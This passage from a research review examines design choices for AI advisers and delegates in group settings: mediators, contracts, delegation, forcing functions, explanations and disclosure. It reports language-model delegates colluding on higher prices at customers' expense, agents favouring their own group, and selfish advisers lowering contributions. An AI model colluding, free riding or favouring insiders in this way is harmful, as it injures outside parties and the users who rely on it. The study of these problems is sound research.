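Users may also opt out, which is difficult to handle when a mediator serves a larger group. In the four-player game with 20 tokens each, everyone earns 32 coins if all four hand their decisions to a mediator that contributes everything. If one player leaves and the mediator keeps contributing for the other three, the player who left earns 44 coins, 12 more than by staying. If the mediator stops contributing instead, everyone earns 20, so nobody gains by leaving, but one person who never joins can prevent all cooperation.

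The mediator could instead contribute whenever at least three players take part. Three participants would then earn 24 coins each, and none of them would gain by leaving, because the mediator would stop contributing and they would earn 20. The fourth player would still prefer to stay out and earn 44, so this rule maintains some cooperation but allows one free rider.

CoopEval's results are consistent with this difficulty. Before users switched models, the mediator achieved 83% of the possible gain from cooperation in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but only 47% in the three-player public goods game. The contract achieved 84% and 88%, respectively. However, a contract took effect only if every player accepted it, so a single refusal could block it too.

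Reputation also works less well if users can replace a delegate with a bad record with a new one. The models in CoopEval treated partners with no record relatively well, which would make doing this attractive. But partners lacked a record only in the first round, so the models may just have been more cooperative at the start.

Even a mechanism that everyone accepts may harm people outside it. Hintze and Adami imagine a carmaker whose self-driving cars give way more readily to cars of the same brand. Such favouritism isn't inevitable. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* divided eight agents into two arbitrary groups and found that the agents largely followed the behaviour they had seen in their own group. When that behaviour was egalitarian, favouritism was close to zero in all 15 models.

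Pricing software shows how cooperation between sellers can harm their customers, and one of CoopEval's games has the same structure. In the story behind the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5, and they cooperate fully when both charge $5. The models saw only unnamed actions and payoffs, not this story. Their average earnings rose from $2.19 without a mechanism to $4.00 with a mediator and $4.13 with a contract. CoopEval counts this as successful cooperation, but in a real market customers would pay the higher prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support such collusion.

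## Design choices for advisers and delegates

Contracts and mediators change the rules between delegates. Designers can also change how a system works with its own user, for example by deciding who makes the final choice or when the user sees advice. Whether such a change helps depends on what goes wrong without it. For example, letting a delegate act without approval helps a group if people's edits make good decisions worse, but hurts it if those edits were all that kept the delegate from free riding.

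### Who makes the final choice

In the bargaining game Zhu and colleagues used, three players hold coloured chips. Each colour is worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knows the others' values. Players take turns proposing a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one at random. A game lasts nine turns, and players keep whatever they gain beyond the starting value of their chips.

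Each of the 81 groups played three games in random order, one with an adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate. On every turn, players could use the AI system or act alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash filled all three roles. In simulated games among AI agents, it had earned more than human groups did.

In an earlier experiment, human groups without AI earned 53.7% of the most they could have earned together. Access to the delegate raised this share by 8.4 percentage points, the coach by 2.6 and the adviser by 0.6. The delegate's advantage is promising but not firmly established. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The baseline also came from different people at a different time.

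When the researchers asked participants which AI role they would use if they played again, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. People who preferred the adviser often said that they liked keeping control.

Users with the adviser asked for help with 55% of their offers. They sent 71% of its suggestions unchanged and edited the rest, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Such caution can reduce both traders' gains, as an invented example shows. Ann values a red chip at 30 cents and a green one at 60, while Ben values them at 50 and 40. The adviser tells Ann to offer six red chips for five green ones, which would gain her $1.20 and Ben $1.00. Ann finds this too bold and offers three for three, which gains her only 90 cents and Ben only 30.

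Only 31% of users with the coach changed their drafted offer after seeing its feedback. When they had to accept or decline someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that people filtered out much of the model's skill. Their own figures for the average joint gain from an accepted trade complicate this:

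| Role available | Offers made with AI | Offers made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 3.29 | 3.11 |

AI-assisted offers were worth almost as much with the adviser as with the delegate, despite the edits. Offers that people made without AI accounted for more than four fifths of the difference in trade value between adviser and delegate games. So editing can explain only a small part of the delegate's advantage, at least among completed trades.

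One possible explanation is that the delegate's generous offers encouraged other players to make better offers. Another is that skilled bargainers chose to play alone when the alternative was to hand over the whole decision. Time pressure may also have contributed. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal. The model took about 10.6 of those seconds to respond, and users of the adviser and the coach still had to read its answer and decide what to do.

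### Adoption as a social dilemma

In games with the delegate, players who never used it for an offer earned 21.6% more than players in the human-only groups, and slightly more than the players who did use it. The 21.6% gain narrowly missed statistical significance before any correction, and it has the same self-selection problem. If good AI offers alone had produced the gain, unassisted players should also have gained in games with the adviser, where a similar number of AI-assisted trades went through. Instead, they earned slightly less than players in the human-only groups.

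Zhu and colleagues call this a social dilemma of adoption, because a person who delegates gives up control while other players share in the benefit. In money terms it isn't one, since their estimates suggest that delegating also pays the person who does it. It becomes a dilemma only if people value control enough. Suppose delegating earns its user 50 cents and each of the other two players 40 cents:

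- If control is worth 30 cents to each player, everyone gains by delegating whatever the others do, and refusing is simply a mistake.
- If control is worth 80 cents, each player does better by refusing, but all three would be 50 cents better off if they all delegated. This is a social dilemma.
- If control is worth $1.50, all three are better off keeping it.

The experiment didn't measure how much people valued control, so it can't show which of these cases applies. It most directly suggests underuse, the reverse of overreliance. Even that judgement needs some care, because the instructions deliberately omitted how well the model played, and it isn't unreasonable to decline to hand over a negotiation to a system of unknown quality.

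Telling people how good a system is would help, but probably not enough. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants worked on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy led people to choose better systems but didn't change how often they delegated. In one condition, participants also saw the quality of each system's data, which was all they needed to avoid the poor ones. They still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything.

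Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window, in which the delegate acts on its own unless the user stops it within a set time. This might make delegation more acceptable to people who want control, but they haven't tested it. They note that the main drawback is that a user who feels obliged to review every action saves little effort and may bring back the cautious edits.

### Why bargaining may not carry over to public goods

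A trade goes through only if the other player accepts it, so a delegate can earn more for its user only by offering something the other player also wants. A contribution to a shared pot needs nobody's agreement, and in the 20-token game the most profitable contribution for the user is zero.

People's departures from profit-seeking also have opposite effects in the two games. In bargaining, people tend to propose small, even swaps, so both sides miss possible gains. In the public goods game, they contribute almost half of their tokens, which makes the group richer. A delegate that strictly sought profit would raise total gains in bargaining but cut average earnings in the public goods game from 25.7 coins to 20.

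Zhu and colleagues suggest that small and even swaps in bargaining help people establish trust and keep cooperation going in longer relationships. Nine turns may be too few to show this benefit. A delegate that avoided such swaps might earn more at first but later find fewer willing partners.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Many designers try to prevent overreliance by making users record their own answer before they see the AI's advice. The idea is that people who can't simply accept a suggestion will think harder and notice when the advice conflicts with their own reasoning. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions.

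*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier studies that supported having people answer before they see an AI's advice. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, answering first reduced overreliance more than explanations did. In another, veterinary radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with an AI system. In the third, people and AI together performed better when the people answered first.

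Their own experiment found the opposite. About 300 people judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI system was wrong about four of the students, and participants got no feedback. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice were significantly more likely to accept wrong advice. The researchers estimate that answering first would raise a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 51%.

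Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to a second view. But the participants had nothing at stake, so they might have paid less attention. Careless participants who had already answered could have kept their first answer, which would have made overreliance look lower.

The studies may conflict less than they seem to, because some measured accuracy and others measured overreliance. If answering first makes people agree with the system more often, and the system is more accurate than they are, both their accuracy and their overreliance rise. In this experiment, people got 67% of cases right before seeing the advice, and the AI system got 73% right.

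Having people answer before they see the AI's advice can also lead them to underuse it. The coach in the bargaining game worked this way, and most of its users ignored feedback that would have improved their offers. Whether people hold on to a first answer or give it up too easily seems to depend on the task.

Other forcing methods have a mixed record too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people who assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three forcing methods tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations, and they worked worst for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work in which such methods made people defer to automation more, and mentions doctors who tire of constant alerts. Users may also resist the methods that work. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution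 Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

A designer could reduce this burden by interrupting people only when they are likely to be careless. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a forced pause that appeared only when a user's trust in the system was high. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate. A 10-second "AI is thinking" message for users with low trust didn't stop them from rejecting good advice.

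All of these studies counted errors in individual judgements, not contributions to a group. In the flood game, every player with an adviser made a provisional choice before receiving advice, yet selfish advisers still lowered contributions considerably. Choosing first may have softened the effect but didn't prevent it. The experiment couldn't test for softening because no group received the advice without choosing first.

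### Explanations and sources

Explanations should help users if they reveal which advice is wrong. But they also make a system look competent, which can persuade people to accept bad advice.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, examined both effects. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and showed about half of the participants which features had led to the AI system's answer. The researchers made the system wrong half of the time. On average, participants switched from right to wrong about once in 12 cases, and from wrong to right 0.6 times.

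People who saw explanations found the system more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with switching to wrong answers more often. Among people with the same level of trust and the same view of who was responsible, those who found the system more transparent switched to wrong answers less often. The harmful effect was the larger of the two.

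This evidence against explanations is weaker than it first appears. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not people's attitudes to the system, so people who found the system clear may have differed in other ways. The direct link between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was small enough to be due to chance. The result about responsibility still matters for groups, because users who think the system is responsible for an error have another reason not to check, besides the fact that someone else may suffer from it.

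The kind of explanation also matters. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors and other participants judged tutoring decisions with help from an AI system. One kind of explanation increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. Expertise gave limited protection, since tutors were still wrong 66% of the time when the system gave a wrong label without any explanation, compared with 76% for the other participants. In the Spillner experiment, listing the three most important facts about a student made no significant difference to overreliance.

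*AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less work than solving the problem alone. In a group, an explanation could therefore remove the temptation to skip checking only if it makes checking easy enough, not if it merely sounds convincing.

Sources may meet this condition more often than explanations do, because a reader can open a cited page and see whether it supports the claim. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong answers. But both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, so people given sources could also stop enquiring too soon.

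### Whether principals can revise their instructions

Groups with fixed delegates often missed the target in the larger collective-risk experiment, partly because nobody could correct a shortfall during play. Letting people step in halfway might solve this, or it might bring back the retaliation that commitment is supposed to prevent.

Suppose four players need 80 coins after ten rounds, and their delegates have paid 9 each, or 36 in total, after five. At that pace, the group will finish with 72. If each principal adds 2 coins over the remaining rounds, the group reaches 80. But if each adds the whole missing 8, the total is 104, and if each leaves it to the others, the total stays at 72. Revision therefore creates a new coordination problem, even when everyone wants to succeed.

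Suppose the same 36 coins came from two players who paid 14 each and two who paid 4 each. If the first two get angry and cut their payments to 4 for the second half, the group finishes with 52. With fixed instructions it would have finished with 72 and still failed, but the same reaction could also cause a group on course for 80 to fail.

No study appears to have tested letting principals change their settings during a collective-risk game. In the closest experiment, by Terrucha and colleagues, principals could change their settings between two complete games and tended to contribute more after a failure. They were also more likely to change how they played than people who had played directly. But after a failed game, the money is lost and everyone starts again, whereas halfway through a game, a principal can still punish a free rider for the first five rounds.

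A good test would randomly assign groups of four to one of four conditions:

- People play directly.
- People use delegates with fixed instructions.
- People use the same delegates but can revise the instructions once, after round five.
- People use delegates with fixed instructions that can take account of the round number and the remaining shortfall.

The last condition matters because the delegates in the existing experiment couldn't respond to a shortfall near the end. If delegates that could respond did as well as those that people could revise, principals would need better tools rather than a chance to revise. The test should also use both a 50% and a 90% risk, since the two earlier experiments used different risks and got different results. Researchers would need about 58 groups in each condition, more than in any condition of the existing experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting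 a rise in the success rate from 50% to 75%.

The researchers would need to record what principals change as well as whether groups succeed. Revision works as correction if principals mostly raise payments when the total is low, and as retaliation if they cut payments when one member has paid little, even though the total is on course. Actual payments matter more than intentions here. In *Making and breaking promises* (Koch and Lange, 2026), a review process increased people's non-binding pledges towards a public good, but higher pledges do not necessarily mean higher contributions.

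A designer could also let principals raise payments but never lower them. This would permit correction and rule out retaliation, but it would give everyone a reason to start low, because they could always pay more later. If all four paid nothing for the first five rounds, they could reach 80 only by each paying the maximum of 4 coins in every remaining round.

Commitment is also safer when it binds everyone. Kurzban et al. (2001) describe experiments by Chen and Komorita in which one player's pledge committed the whole group to the same amount, so nobody who pledged risked being exploited. Contributions were as high as 73% of what players had. A programmed delegate commits only its own principal, who risks contributing more than the others.

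The same trade-off applies to the veto window. In bargaining, a veto might reassure people enough to let a good delegate bargain for them. In a collective-risk game, it would let an angry principal block a payment in any round, which would remove the commitment.

### Instructions, disclosure and visible checks

Köbis and colleagues found that people were much less honest when they could set a goal on a dial than when they had to spell out what to report. A delegate should therefore ask its principal for specific instructions and describe a selfish or dishonest option in plain words. This takes more work for the principal and leaves more room for mistakes. It also isn't enough to produce cooperation. According to RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), participants in the four-game study had full control over how their delegates acted, but delegation still reduced cooperation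 in three games.

Whether to disclose an AI delegate is a harder choice. Dvorak and colleagues found that people trusted and cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, but not when they only suspected it. A designer who cared only about earnings in that experiment would hide the delegate. Zhu and colleagues hid theirs, and they warn that its benefits to other players might disappear if those players knew about it. If disclosure cut joint earnings by 6%, as in the ChatGPT experiment, groups with Zhu and colleagues' delegate would still earn about 9% more than human groups. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different games.

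Hiding AI use denies other people information they may want before they agree to something, and those who find out later may trust everyone less. It may also be illegal. Erlei and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system.

Two approaches might reduce the loss of trust from disclosing AI use. One is to disclose what the delegate will do as well as that it is AI, for example that it will contribute as long as the others do. Another is to let people see results over several rounds. Mutzner and colleagues ran a ten-round game in which labelling a group member as AI made almost no difference to contributions. Neither approach has been tested directly as a remedy.

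The only support for making checks visible comes from a simulation by Biswas, in which showing agents when their neighbours had verified an answer kept unchecked use of AI answers from spreading. An office could copy this by recording who checked each document and what they found. Recording the findings is better than ticking a box, because people can tick a box without checking anything. People whose checks mostly benefit others may still need time set aside to do them.

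### The choices compared

The table lists the best available evidence for each choice, including evidence that the choice fails. Most of the experiments measured individual accuracy or behavior in a single kind of game, so even a well-supported choice needs testing in the setting where people will use it.

| Design choice | Problem it addresses | Best evidence | Kind of evidence | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
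| Let a delegate act without approval | Cautious edits and ignored advice | Higher group earnings in bargaining, not significant after correction (Zhu and colleagues) | Experiment | Loss of control; a selfish delegate may free ride in a public goods game |
| Give users a veto window | Reluctance to give up control | Proposed by Zhu and colleagues, untested | Argument | Effort of monitoring; allows retaliation |
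| Show each system's accuracy | Reliance on poor systems | People chose better systems (Erlei and colleagues) | Experiment | Good systems remain underused |
| Ask for an answer before giving advice | Unthinking acceptance | Mixed: less overreliance in an earlier study, more in the study by Spillner and colleagues | Experiments | Time and frustration; good advice ignored |
| Explain the advice | Difficulty telling good advice from bad | Helps when checking is easier than solving the task (*AI Watchdog*) | Experiments | Can increase trust in wrong advice |
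| Cite sources | Effort of checking | People rejected more wrong answers (*Is That Clear?*) | Experiment | Fewer follow-up questions |
| Allow one revision during play | Errors that principals can't correct | Principals adjusted contributions between games (Terrucha and colleagues) | Experiment, but not during play | May allow retaliation |
| Require specific instructions | Selfishness behind a vague goal | More honesty with explicit rules (Köbis and colleagues) | Experiment | More work and more misunderstandings |
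| Disclose AI use | Deception of other people | Less cooperation when people knew (Dvorak and colleagues) | Experiment | Loss of trust |
| Make checks visible | Unchecked use that spreads by example | Unchecked use stopped spreading (Biswas) | Simulation | Record-keeping; checks done for show |
| Add contracts or mediators between delegates | Selfish delegates | More cooperation among language models (Tewolde and colleagues) | Simulation | Needs enforcement; can support collusion |
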